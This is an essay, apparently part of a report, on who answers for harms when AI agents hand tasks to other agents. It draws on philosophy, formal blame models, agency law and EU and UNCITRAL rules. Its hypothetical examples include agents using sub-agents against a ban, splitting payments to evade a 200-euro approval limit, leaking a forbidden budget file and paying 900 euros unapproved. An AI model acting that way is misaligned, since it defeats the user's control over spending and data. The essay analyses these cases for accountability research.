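A person may have to answer for a harm without being to blame for it. In Porter's view, people who delegate escape blame only if they were not negligent, they considered the moral side of the risk, such as whether the people exposed to it also benefit from it, and their purpose in delegating justifies the risk. She applies this to Jacinta, whose self-driving car injures a child on the way to the supermarket. Jacinta is partly to blame if she was just enjoying a new toy, but she may not be if she chose the car because it is safer or pollutes less, though she still has to answer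 for her decision.

This standard is strict because Porter doesn't count a morally neutral purpose, such as convenience, as a justification. The office customer would therefore share the blame for the shop's lost orders even if she had been careful, and so would developers who released the search agent only to make money. Porter defends the strictness by arguing that the risks are serious, because autonomous systems can hurt people in ways that nobody foresees or can stop. She adds that a more lenient standard would let people hide their own decisions behind a machine.

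Her reply is convincing for cars and missiles but less so for stock queries. Most people would accept that convenience can justify a small risk of a small harm. A more plausible standard would require only that the purpose be important enough to justify the risk. Adopting it would mean giving up Porter's claim that only morally praiseworthy delegation escapes blame, but her main argument, that people must answer for what they delegate, doesn't depend on that claim.

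### When an agent makes the second delegation

Porter assumes that a person always decides to hand a task to the system that carries it out. This is true of the assistant but not of the search agent, which got its task from the assistant. The closest case she discusses is a system that passes work to a human, such as a self-driving car that asks its driver to take over. In that case, she suggests tracing responsibility back to the people who delegated to the system. In the office example, we would trace it from the search agent through the assistant to the customer and the assistant's developers.

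The wording of Porter's principle allows this. People answer for the consequences of their system's outputs, and the assistant's message to the search agent was one of its outputs. However, the reasons behind the principle don't carry over as easily. The assistant started the search, and the search agent took over part of the work, but Porter doubts that a present-day system can authorise anyone to act in its name. The authority must therefore come from a person, and who that is depends on how the handoff came about:

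- If the customer told the assistant that it could use other agents, she authorised the handoff.
- If the developers gave the assistant a fixed list of search agents, they authorised it, and the customer answers mainly for using the assistant.
- If the assistant found the search agent on an open marketplace, the developers authorised it to look for agents but never approved this one. They have to answer for letting it choose without checks.
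- If the developers had forbidden the assistant to use other agents and it did so anyway, nobody authorised the handoff. The customer and the developers may have to answer for relying on an assistant that could break this rule, but it is a stretch to treat them as if they had hired the search agent themselves.

Porter notes that a human assistant who deliberately exceeded their instructions would share the responsibility. But Porter argues that current systems are not moral agents, so the software assistant cannot take a share. Either people take on that share as well, or a small part of the responsibility falls to no one.

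The search agent also has developers, who released it for others to use and could have capped its queries. Porter's argument therefore extends to chains, but the customer's share of the responsibility shrinks with each handoff that she neither made nor expected, and more falls on the people who decided what the agents may do. People could not distance themselves from a harm by adding agents, because they would have to answer for the decision to add them.

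### Tracking and tracing

Porter explains who answers when people lack control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) ask what it takes for people to have enough control, which they call "meaningful human control". They set two conditions, neither of which requires a person to approve every step. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for its effects.

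Tracing in this sense differs from the traceability of a value or decision. A complete record of the office purchases would not satisfy the tracing condition if everyone named in it misunderstood what the agents could do.

Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose the search agent drops a supplier whose drivers are on strike over unpaid wages, although nobody gave it a rule about strikes. It is responding to the customer's concern for workers, so tracking holds. But tracing fails because nobody understands what the system is doing. The customer thinks the assistant simply repeats her last order, and the companies behind the agents don't know that their products make such judgements.

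Now suppose a manager at the company that runs the purchasing agent knows that splitting an order into smaller payments gets around the 200-euro limit, and she accepts responsibility for this. The agent then splits an order. The tracing condition is met, but the tracking condition is not, because the agent has not responded to the customer's reason for wanting to approve large payments.

A critic could object that the tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant. The customer may want a quick search, while the shop owner wants her website to keep working. A defender can answer that the condition concerns moral reasons, so the agents must consider both the shop and the customer. This is a good answer, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each reason.

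For chains, the tracing condition should also require someone to understand how the agents behave together. One engineer may understand the assistant and another the search agent, while nobody understands what happens when the assistant starts twenty search agents at once.

### Responsibility as a role

*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2024) treats moral responsibility as a role within a system of people and machines and distributes it among both, whereas every argument so far has looked for a person who can answer. It does so partly because artificial agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise. The paper therefore calls for agents that can assess their own decisions against ethical guidelines. In the office example, the search agent might be responsible for limiting its queries, the purchasing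 agent for checking payments, and the customer for stating what she cares about.

But a system can have a role without being able to answer for it. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that making a commitment means taking part in a practice in which others can challenge you, sanction you and make you bear the consequences. A language model can write the shop owner an apology, but it loses nothing if she rejects it. Fenoglio argues that more capable models would not change this, because they lack a standing among others rather than a skill. Porter similarly argues that causing harm is not enough to make something answerable for it. A mosquito that infects a sleeping child with malaria does grave harm, but nobody thinks it acts immorally.

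Defenders of the role view could reply that they are describing who should do what beforehand, not who should answer afterwards. Porter accepts that responsibility for carrying out a task can pass to a system even though moral responsibility does not, so the two views are compatible. The role view also helps an investigator see which agent failed to do its part. But the shop owner would still need to know which person answers for the search agent's failure.

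On a stronger version of the view, the search agent would answer for its own choices. That would require institutions in which an agent could lose something that mattered to it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines the necessary standing. Porter thinks future systems might bear a small share of moral responsibility if they learned to act out of concern for others.

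### Answering only for oneself

Promise theory, first developed to describe the autonomous software agent CFEngine, divides responsibility differently. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) applies it to agents built on language models. A promise here is any announcement of what an agent intends to do, and the basic rule is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself." Burgess presents this rule as a fact about what an independent agent can control.

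Burgess derives the Downstream Principle from this rule. Under the principle, whoever receives something decides whether to accept it and is responsible for that decision. When someone throws a ball, for example, the catcher decides whether to catch it. Similarly, the language model is responsible for responding to a prompt, and the software around it is responsible for acting on the response, however inappropriate. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent, and the end user has the final responsibility for using the service at all.

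When the assistant hands off a purchase, it can promise to pass on the customer's 200-euro limit, but not that the purchasing agent will obey it. If the assistant kept control of the money and checked each payment before releasing it, it could promise that no payment above the limit would go out without her approval. A customer who wants to know whether her limit is safe should therefore ask which agent can enforce it.

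The Downstream Principle, however, seems to make the shop responsible even though it is the victim, because its website received the queries and could in principle have refused them. Burgess can reply that an agent is also responsible for cleaning up any mess it causes for third parties, and that negligent operation can shift the blame. These rules are sensible, but they are further judgements about who ought to answer for the harm, and they don't follow from the claim that each agent controls only itself.

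The owner's ultimate responsibility raises a similar problem. If, as promise theory holds, nobody can promise anything on another agent's behalf, an owner cannot promise that her agent will behave well. She can still answer for her own decision to run it and for the safeguards she promised, which brings the theory close to Porter's position.

Burgess also suggests extending responsibility to the agents when tracing it to people becomes impractical. But if Fenoglio is right, a machine doesn't become able to answer for a choice just because the choice is hard to trace to a person.

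### Many hands

The shop owner can now question the customer, the teams that released the assistant and the search agent, and perhaps the company that trained the language model. Each can truthfully say that they contributed only a little. This is the problem of many hands. Dennis Thompson, who described it in 1980, argued that people's responsibility need not match the size of their causal contribution. Porter explains that responsibility also depends on how much control they had and whether they could have changed the procedures. An engineer who could have capped the queries months earlier may be more responsible than the customer whose request set off the search.

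The problem is harder when knowledge is scattered too. Suppose one team knows that the assistant starts twenty search agents at once, and another knows that each agent sends a hundred queries a minute. They could have predicted the outage only by combining what they knew. Porter replies that each person is still partly responsible for their own part. She also wants those who approve a system to consider decisions made elsewhere in the network. The assistant's team should therefore have asked how many queries each search agent sends, and it can be held responsible for not asking.

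Even so, spreading responsibility over so many people may satisfy nobody. Porter imagines telling the injured child's mother that three or more groups of people are all responsible, and admits that this would hardly comfort her. Porter therefore narrows the list to those who make the final decision at each stage, and suggests requiring them to name themselves and document their reasons. She allows that some may bear more responsibility than others but offers no numerical measure. Dignum similarly calls for a clear chain of responsibility from an agent's decision to its user, owner, manufacturer and developer.

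The worry about spreading responsibility is partly mistaken, because sharing a duty to explain doesn't make it smaller. If four people share the cost of the lost orders, each pays less, but each can still owe the shop owner a full explanation of their own decision. The more practical danger is that each waits for the others to reply first. Naming one party in advance to handle complaints would help, whatever the law says about who must eventually pay.

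### What argument can settle

People can be responsible for harm they could not control at the time, as the drunk driver is, so the first premise of the gap argument is false unless it allows for earlier control. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, so this requires no experiment. An experiment also could not settle whether convenience justifies a given risk to the shop, because two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about that.

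Other premises are empirical. We could measure how well developers can predict their agents by asking them for forecasts before release and comparing these with what the agents do. To test tracking, we could change one morally relevant fact about a supplier and see whether the agent's choice changes as it should. To test tracing, we could ask the person who has accepted responsibility to name the situations in which the system will fail.

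In chains of agents, it also matters whether customers know that their assistants pass work on. A customer who knows this and keeps using the assistant has arguably authorised the handoffs. If most customers do not know, their consent cannot provide the authority that Porter's argument requires, and the developers who allowed the assistant to delegate bear more responsibility.

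## Formal models of responsibility in a chain of agents

Porter accepts that some people in a chain may bear more responsibility than others, but she offers no way to measure the difference. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to do so. They represent the chain as a graph in which each node is an action by a person, agent or tool, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first can affect the second. A formula then scores each node by how much it mattered to the outcome.

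### The degree of responsibility

An obvious counterfactual test is whether the harm would have happened without the act. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern use an election to show where this test fails. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes passes the test, because changing any one of them would have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote passes, so the victory seems to have no cause.

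Their solution is to let other facts change first. If five of the other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote would have been decisive. The degree of responsibility of an act is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes it takes before the outcome depends on this act. Each voter gets 1/6 after an 11–0 win and 1 after a 6–5 win. An act that was not a cause gets 0.

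To apply the formula, someone must first write a causal model, with a variable for each relevant fact and an equation for how it depends on the others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest fire. If either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start the fire, the fire variable is the maximum of the other two. If both are needed, it is the minimum.

Some evidence suggests that the formula matches how people judge members of a group. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado using a triangle-counting game. The formula predicted participants' judgements better than the simple counterfactual test or a model based on how far off each player's count was. But the participants were judging other players, so the results don't show that the formula's numbers suit a chain of software agents.

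### Two agents send a forbidden file

Suppose the office customer tells her assistant never to share the office's budget with suppliers. The assistant leaves this limit out when it hands the work to two purchasing agents, and each of them sends the budget file to the same supplier. Either message alone would have revealed the budget. Let $O=1$ mean that the assistant drops the limit, $A_1=1$ and $A_2=1$ that the first and second purchasing agents send the file, and $H=1$ that the supplier learns the budget. If both agents would have obeyed the limit, the equations are

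$$A_1=O,\qquad A_2=O,\qquad H=\max(A_1,A_2)$$

If the assistant had passed the limit on, neither purchasing agent would have sent the file. No other change is needed, so $k=0$ and the assistant's degree of responsibility is 1. If only the first agent had not sent the file, the supplier would still have learned the budget from the second. The first agent's act becomes decisive only if we also change the second agent's act, so $k=1$ and its degree is 1/2. The same holds for the second agent.

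The assistant's degree depends on what the purchasing agents would have done with a limit they never received:

| If the assistant had passed on the limit | Assistant | Each purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents would have obeyed it | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only one would have obeyed it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Neither would have obeyed it | 0 | 1/2 |

All three rows produce the same messages and the same leak, so an investigator cannot use a record of what happened to tell them apart. She would have to run the purchasing agents again with the limit included.

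An agent's degree of responsibility can also depend on whether the model records timing. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If the model records only who threw, each child has a degree of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0. Likewise, if the first agent's message reached the supplier a minute before the second's, adding arrival times to the model would reduce the second agent's degree from 1/2 to 0, although it sent the same file. Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because people can then focus their argument on which model better describes the world. It also gives whoever draws the graph a lot of influence over the result. For example, the team that wrote the assistant's instructions cannot be a cause if the graph has no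 node for it.

### Why every link in a simple chain gets 1

Now suppose there is only one purchasing agent. The assistant drops the limit, the agent attaches the file, and an email tool delivers it. Each act was necessary for the leak, so each has a degree of 1. The customer's original request was also necessary, so it gets 1 too if we include it as a node. The same is true of a chain with ten handoffs. The measure therefore cannot rank the links of a simple chain, where people would most like to know who mattered more.

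Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" may be a better name for what they measure. A voter who decides a 1–0 vote and one of the hundred who win a 100–99 vote both get a score of 1, even though the second may feel that responsibility is more widely shared. Halpern also reviews a refinement that considers how normal an event is. Since requests are normal and dropping a limit is not, this could distinguish the assistant's omission from the requests. But somebody has to decide what counts as normal, and that judgement, rather than the causal structure, would distinguish the links.

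Another proposed refinement gives the nodes weights. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. They state that each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and suggest weights to make the first person more responsible. By their definition, though, both should get 1, because removing either load would have saved the porch. Their weighted formula would also give both 1, since no other change is needed. The weights help only when each act could have done the harm without the other. If we gave the two purchasing agents weights of 9 and 1, their degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1, but someone would have to justify those weights.

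When several agents each do enough to cause the harm, adding more of them reduces each one's degree of responsibility. If twenty purchasing agents send the same file, each has a degree of 1/20. As Chockler and Halpern point out, American tort law often rejects this kind of reduction, so someone who wrongfully causes an injury doesn't owe less because somebody else caused it too. The reduction is more useful for designing safeguards. If three programs check every outgoing message and any of them can block it, each has a degree of 1/3 for keeping the budget private, and the budget stays private even if any two fail. If only one program checks, its degree is 1 and the budget's privacy depends entirely on it.

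### Including what people knew

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame separately, as the expected degree of responsibility given what someone believed before acting:

$$\text{blame}=\sum_s \Pr(s)\times \text{responsibility in situation } s$$

In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. Only one marksman has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as the others to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

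The degree of blame depends on whether we use what someone actually believed or what they should have believed. Suppose the assistant's developers expected it to drop a limit and leak a file in 1% of such requests. Their degree of blame for releasing it would be 0.01. If tests they should have run would have shown a rate of 20%, it would be 0.2. The formula does not determine which tests they should have run.

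It is even less clear how to apply this to the purchasing agents, because we would need to know what probability a language model gave to the file being confidential. An investigator could use the information in the agent's input instead. An agent that received neither the limit nor any other sign of confidentiality would then get a degree of blame close to 0, and one that received the limit and ignored it would get a high one.

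### Dividing a loss among agents

Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, and in the budget case they add up to 2, so dividing a bill requires a different method. *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) describes a traveller who dies of thirst after one companion poisons his water canteen and another empties it. The companions are clearly responsible together, but it is unclear how responsible each one is. One suggestion in the literature is to use methods that economists developed for sharing costs.

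Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare several such methods for agents that act over time, where earlier choices affect later ones. The agents share a single goal, and each has a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every possible situation. The total blame to distribute is the gap between the best result that the agents could have achieved together and the result that their actual policies produce:

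$$\Delta = J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^b)$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, $\pi^*$ is the best joint policy and $\pi^b$ the actual one. For any group of agents $S$, $\Delta_S$ is the improvement that the group could have achieved by changing its own policies while everyone else's stayed the same. The methods combine these improvements differently:

- Marginal contribution blames each agent for the improvement that it could have achieved alone.
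- The Shapley value imagines the agents correcting their policies one after another, and averages the improvement that each adds over all possible orders.
- The Banzhaf index averages the improvement that an agent would add to every possible group of the others.
- Average participation, the researchers' own method, takes what each group could have achieved, splits it equally among the members whose choices can matter, and averages over all groups.

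Suppose the leaked budget costs the customer 600 euros. The assistant could have prevented this alone by passing on the limit. The purchasing agents could have prevented it only together, by both refusing to send budgets to suppliers. Without discounting, the formulas give the following amounts in euros:

| Method | Assistant | Each purchasing agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 600 | 0 | 600 |
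| Banzhaf index | 450 | 150 | 750 |
| Shapley value | 400 | 100 | 600 |
| Average participation | 200 | 114 | 429 |

All the methods assign the most blame to the assistant, but they differ on almost everything else. Marginal contribution assigns no blame to the purchasing agents, for the same reason that the counterfactual test assigns none to the voters in an 11–0 election. The Banzhaf index assigns blame that adds up to more than the loss, and average participation leaves 171 euros unassigned. In a chain of only the assistant and one purchasing agent, each could have prevented the leak alone, so the Shapley value assigns 300 euros to each and doesn't rank the links either.

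Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of assigning blame can meet four conditions at once: distribute exactly the whole loss, treat agents with equal contributions equally, assign nothing to agents that contribute nothing, and never increase an agent's blame for performing better while the others stay the same. The Shapley value meets the first three conditions but not the last.

In one simulation, an agent steers a figure across a grid, and a second agent can overrule it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent performs best when it correctly predicts what the first will do, so it should receive the least blame in that case. It did under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index. A company that trained a supervising agent to minimise its blame under the Shapley value could therefore end up with a worse supervisor.

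These methods require a model of the environment, a reward that everyone accepts as the measure of success, and every agent's policy, including for situations that never occurred. If investigators can only estimate the policies, they can easily assign an agent too much blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose assigning each agent the least blame consistent with the evidence, following the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The drawback is that less of the loss gets assigned as the uncertainty grows.

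The calculations also take much more computation as agents are added, because the number of possible groups roughly doubles with each one. Three agents can form seven groups, while an assistant and twenty search agents can form about two million.

### The responsibility tensor

So far the blame has gone to agents, although the customer would want to know which people or companies to ask. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, start with a list that links every component to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it. They then define the causal contribution $\kappa$ of a party $p$ to a harm $\omega$ as the difference between two probabilities:

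$$\kappa = P_{\text{actual}}(\omega)-P_{\text{without } p}(\omega)$$

A party's causal contribution to a harm is the probability of the harm in the run as it happened, minus its probability if we remove or neutralise that party's relevant decisions and keep the rest of the run the same. For example, if a leak has a probability of 0.9 when an assistant drops a limit and 0.2 when it doesn't, the company behind the assistant has a causal contribution of 0.7.

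A party's share of responsibility $\rho$ is proportional to its causal contribution if a reasonably informed actor in its role should have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to an "institutional layer", which includes standards and certification, if that layer could have closed the gap but did not. The shares add up to 1.

The responsibility tensor is a table with three dimensions: the party, the harm, and the kind of responsibility, such as law, professional practice or ethics. Each kind has a weight $w_k$, and a party's overall share is the weighted sum of its entries:

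$$\rho(p,\omega)=\sum_k w_k\,R[p,\omega,d_k]$$

This makes disagreements visible. Hu and colleagues want those who govern a particular use to set the weights openly, so that others can challenge them. But the weights can decide who has the largest share of responsibility. Suppose the assistant's company has entries of 0.2 for law and 0.8 for practice, and the purchasing company has 0.7 and 0.1. With equal weights, their shares are 0.5 and 0.4. With weights of 0.7 for law and 0.3 for practice, their shares are 0.38 and 0.52. Nobody's causal contribution has changed, so it is hard to see how the shares can also remain proportional to it.

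A more serious problem appears when the two purchasing agents belong to different companies. If we remove either company's decisions, the other's message still reveals the budget, so both companies have a causal contribution of $1-1=0$. If one company ran both agents, its contribution would be 1. Hu and colleagues include a rule that foreseeable contributors cannot escape responsibility because a system is complex, but it covers only contributions above zero. Allowing other acts to change before removing a company's decisions, as Chockler and Halpern do, would fix this.

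The proportionality rule also does not determine the institutional share. Contributions of 0.6 and 0.3 are consistent with shares of 0.6 and 0.3, which leave 0.1 for the institution, and with shares of 0.2 and 0.1, which leave 0.7.

Investigators need several things to fill in the tensor: records of each step and each tool's permissions, reruns with individual components removed or changed, evidence of what each party could have foreseen, and the weights. Hu and colleagues made a start by building monitors that read the record of an unfinished run and estimate whether it will fail. The trained monitors did substantially better than chance on four sets of test tasks.

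In one of WebArena's web tasks, a monitor estimated a failure risk of 0.51 when an agent entered a poorly chosen search query about a quarter of the way through. The researchers attribute this to the developer of the agent's search skill, who failed to specify where the agent should search. This attribution is the researchers' own judgement and did not come from the monitor. The 0.51 is the risk with the developer's work in place. To calculate that work's causal contribution, the researchers would also need the risk with a better skill.

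### How much intent gets lost

Another model ignores who did what and estimates how much of the principal's intent reaches the end of the chain. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, suppose that each handoff loses a share $\varepsilon$ of the intent that reaches it. After one handoff, $1-\varepsilon$ remains. The second handoff keeps the same proportion of that, which leaves $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, and so on. After $k$ handoffs, the loss is

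$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

With $\varepsilon=0.03$, five handoffs lose 14.1% and ten lose 26.3%, so losses that look harmless at each step can add up to a serious loss. Darapaneni and colleagues call this a conceptual model, and the 3% is illustrative, not estimated from any real chain.

If a request has a hundred separate details, losing 14.1% of someone's intent could mean losing about fourteen of them. But the ban on sharing the budget is a single rule, which an agent either follows or doesn't. For a limit like this, it makes more sense to read $\varepsilon$ as the probability that a handoff loses the limit, which gives a 14.1% chance of losing it over five handoffs.

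The formula assumes that every handoff is equally risky and that losses are independent. Experiments that measured where limits disappear contradict the first assumption. A designer who relied on it would spread checks evenly along the chain, when one check at the riskiest handoff might do more good.

The second assumption is doubtful when the agents run on the same language model. Suppose that 3% of limits have wording that every agent misunderstands, and the rest always survive. The first handoff loses 3%, as before, but ten handoffs still lose only 3%, because the later agents misunderstand the same limits. Errors can also make further errors more likely. If the first agent shortens "never share the budget with suppliers" to "be careful with the budget", the next agent may drop the limit, and the total loss could exceed the formula's estimate.

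The formula also doesn't allow for a later agent recovering a lost limit. If every agent received the customer's original words along with its own instructions, a later agent could notice what an earlier one had left out. Darapaneni and colleagues instead recommend giving each agent no more authority than the agent before it had. This wouldn't preserve the customer's intent any better, but it would limit the damage. If she authorised 500 euros in total, even an agent that knew nothing about her wishes could not spend more than that.

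### Acts, blame and values

Someone can score high in any of these models without having done anything wrong. In the simple chain, the customer has a degree of responsibility of 1 just for making a reasonable request. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise draws on psychological theories of blame to distinguish causing something from being responsible for it, and being responsible from being to blame, since a person may have an excuse or a justification. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which they consider necessary for moral judgement. Triantafyllou and colleagues judge agents by results, but note that one could instead judge them by whether they followed a set of rules. By that standard, the assistant broke a rule, but the purchasing agents did not, because they never received it.

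A blameworthiness score for a software agent can be useful even if software cannot be held accountable. Yazdanpanah and colleagues accept that retribution against a machine is meaningless, but suggest that degrees of blameworthiness could guide its training. Developers could then use the assistant's score to decide what to correct, but they would still have a duty to explain the leak.

The models can also miss values entirely, because they only measure contributions to outcomes the modeller has included. Suppose the modeller lists two harms, a leaked budget and an unapproved payment above 200 euros. If the agents avoid both but buy from a firm that mistreats its workers, every node gets a responsibility score of 0, and the graph doesn't show that the customer's concern for workers had no effect on the purchase.

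One could include values by adding a node for each value and an equation for how it affects the agent's choice. This is easy for the norm-selection program that let the assistant pay a fraudulent supplier without asking. The assistant would have asked first if the customer had given control a higher weight or if the designer had rated the norm lower, so her weight and the designer's rating each have a degree of responsibility of 1. We can conclude from this that her values affected the payment, but we cannot determine whether the norm was really hers or the designer's.

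Nobody can write down the equation that connects a value to a choice made by an assistant built on a language model. Researchers can only estimate the equation by changing the value in the customer's request, rerunning the chain many times and comparing what the agents do.

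## What law and developers' rules say about whom an agent acts for

Suppose the purchasing agent pays a supplier 900 euros without asking, although the customer wanted to approve any payment above 200. A responsibility score would not determine whether the supplier has a valid contract or whether the customer has to accept the goods. Courts settle such disputes with rules about when one party's act counts as another's. Companies that build language models have their own rules about whose instructions the models should follow, and these don't always give priority to the same person as the legal rules do.

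### How agency law links an act to a principal

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares software agents with human agents under American agency law. Under that law, a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. If the agent has authority to make a contract and discloses whom they represent, the contract binds the principal and the third party, such as a supplier, but not the agent.

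Actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do. It includes implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent who may spend up to 100 dollars to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. The post costs 75 dollars but has been unreliable, so the agent may reasonably choose a courier for 95.

Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led the third party to believe. If a company gives someone the title and business cards of a vice president of operations, a supplier may rely on these when that person signs a large order. The company must honour the order even if it had privately forbidden it.

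A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards. She must know the important facts and accept the whole transaction, so she can't keep the goods and reject the price. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention a business owner who honoured the wrong prices his software had quoted to customers. This resembles ratification, although he may only have wanted to keep his customers happy.

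An agent may appoint a sub-agent only if the principal has authorised this or appears to have done so. The appointing agent is then responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct.

Agents who exceed their authority can be liable to both the principal and third parties. If an agent is told to spend 100 dollars on sending a document and spends 150, the agent may have to pay the principal the difference. A third party, such as a supplier, who loses money because an agent lacked authority can sue the agent. Suppliers therefore don't have to check every agent's instructions, and agents have a reason to stay within them.

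### Where software does not fit

Software cannot agree to work for anyone, owe anyone a duty or pay damages, so rules that depend on the agent, such as the agent's liability for exceeding their authority, are very hard to apply to it. Rules that depend on the principal's behaviour are easier to apply. If a customer opens an account with a supplier and pays for every order that arrives through it, the supplier can rely on that conduct whether a person or a program places the orders. Implied authority falls in between. Nobody can say what a program "reasonably understands", but a court could ask what a reasonable person would take the instruction to allow.

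The rule about sub-agents carries over to software least well. A human assistant who hired a purchasing agent would be liable to the customer for that agent's mistakes, but a software assistant can't be liable. The company behind the assistant might be liable instead if it had agreed to buy supplies on her behalf. If it only sold her a tool, her claim would depend on the terms of sale and on the law about defective products and services. So when one program hands work to another, she can be left with no one who is liable in the way a human assistant would be.

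Some legal scholars, such as Jonathan Zittrain, want us to take the legal sense of the word "agent" seriously. Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to software. They would treat that law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and let engineers find other ways to do both. One way is through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. For example, a shop's API can require a valid payment card, and the bank can decline the payment.

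Riedl and Desai consider these safeguards fairly robust, and add that banks can often reverse a mistaken purchase. But a 900-euro payment would go through if the customer's card allowed it, unless somebody had entered her 200-euro limit into the payment system. Reversing the payment would return her money but would not settle whether the supplier had a valid contract.

Courts can sometimes hold a company responsible for its software's statements without treating the software as an agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable because its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved one company and its chatbot, so it offers little guidance on a chain of agents from several companies.

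### Software as a tool

The Model Law on Automated Contracting avoids the question of whether software can be an agent. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted it in July 2024 and later published it with a guide. A model law is a template that binds people only where a state enacts it. The overview of enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September has no column for this law and so records no enactment, though this doesn't prove that no state has enacted it.

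Article 7 determines whose action it is when an automated system makes or performs a contract:

- If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, the procedure applies.
- Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
- It still belongs to that person if the outcome was unexpected.

The guide explains that automated systems are tools with no will or legal personality. The user is the person with the strongest link to the action. Factors that help identify the user include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefits, the nature of the contract and the customs of the trade. The user doesn't have to know about each operation.

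Attribution in this sense is only a first step towards liability, which the Model Law leaves to other rules. The Model Law also leaves agency law in place, because the user may be acting for someone else, and it doesn't affect claims against the company that provides the system.

The drafters considered a rule for inferring a party's intent from how the system was programmed and the circumstances in which it was used, but they dropped it and left the matter to judges. An order can therefore be attributed to the customer under article 7 even if it reflects nothing she wanted, so legal attribution does not establish where a value came from.

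Under article 8, which states may leave out, the other party cannot rely on an action if the person to whom it is attributed could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that this person did not expect it. The parties can agree on a different rule. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for businesses that contract through automated systems. The May 2026 draft still needs the European Law Institute's approval.

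### Who has to honour the 900-euro order

The customer's position depends on whether a person or a program placed the order, and on what the supplier knew.

| Situation | Person, under agency law | Program, under articles 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier knows nothing of the limit, and the customer has never suggested that the agent may spend 900 euros | She need not honour the order | She probably must |
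| She has paid similar orders before without complaint | She must, because of apparent authority | She must |
| The order itself stated the 200-euro limit | She need not | She probably need not |
| She learns the price and keeps the goods | She must, because she has ratified the order | She probably must, under ordinary contract law |

If the supplier has no way of knowing about the limit, the customer is worse off using software than a human agent. A human agent without authority would not bind her, and the supplier would have to claim against the agent. The Model Law starts from the principle that businesses bear the risk of what their automated systems do. Article 8 would help the customer only if the supplier should have noticed that something was wrong, for example because the 900 euro order was for one box of pens rather than for a range of office supplies.

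A limit she gives only to her own tools would protect her less than one the supplier can also see, for instance in a signed proof of authority sent with the order.

She might also argue that the assistant's company used the purchasing agent, because the company chose it and controlled its settings. The guide lists the relevant factors but does not rank them. The customer probably has the strongest link to the order, since the supplies are for her office. If the company bought supplies in bulk and resold them, the company would have the stronger link.

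### Providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act (2024) assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. The customer's office would be a deployer, and the companies behind the assistant and the purchasing agent would normally be providers. The company that trained the language model has separate duties, such as giving technical information to companies that build on the model.

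The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. An agent that orders paper would not normally count as one. Once these duties apply, providers must make sure that a high-risk system can log events and that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. A deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on a provider's duties.

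The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with companies that supply its components, covering the information and technical access they will give. The agreement could help an investigator reconstruct a chain that runs through several companies. But the Act doesn't determine whether the customer owes the supplier 900 euros, which remains a matter of contract law.

### Whose instructions come first

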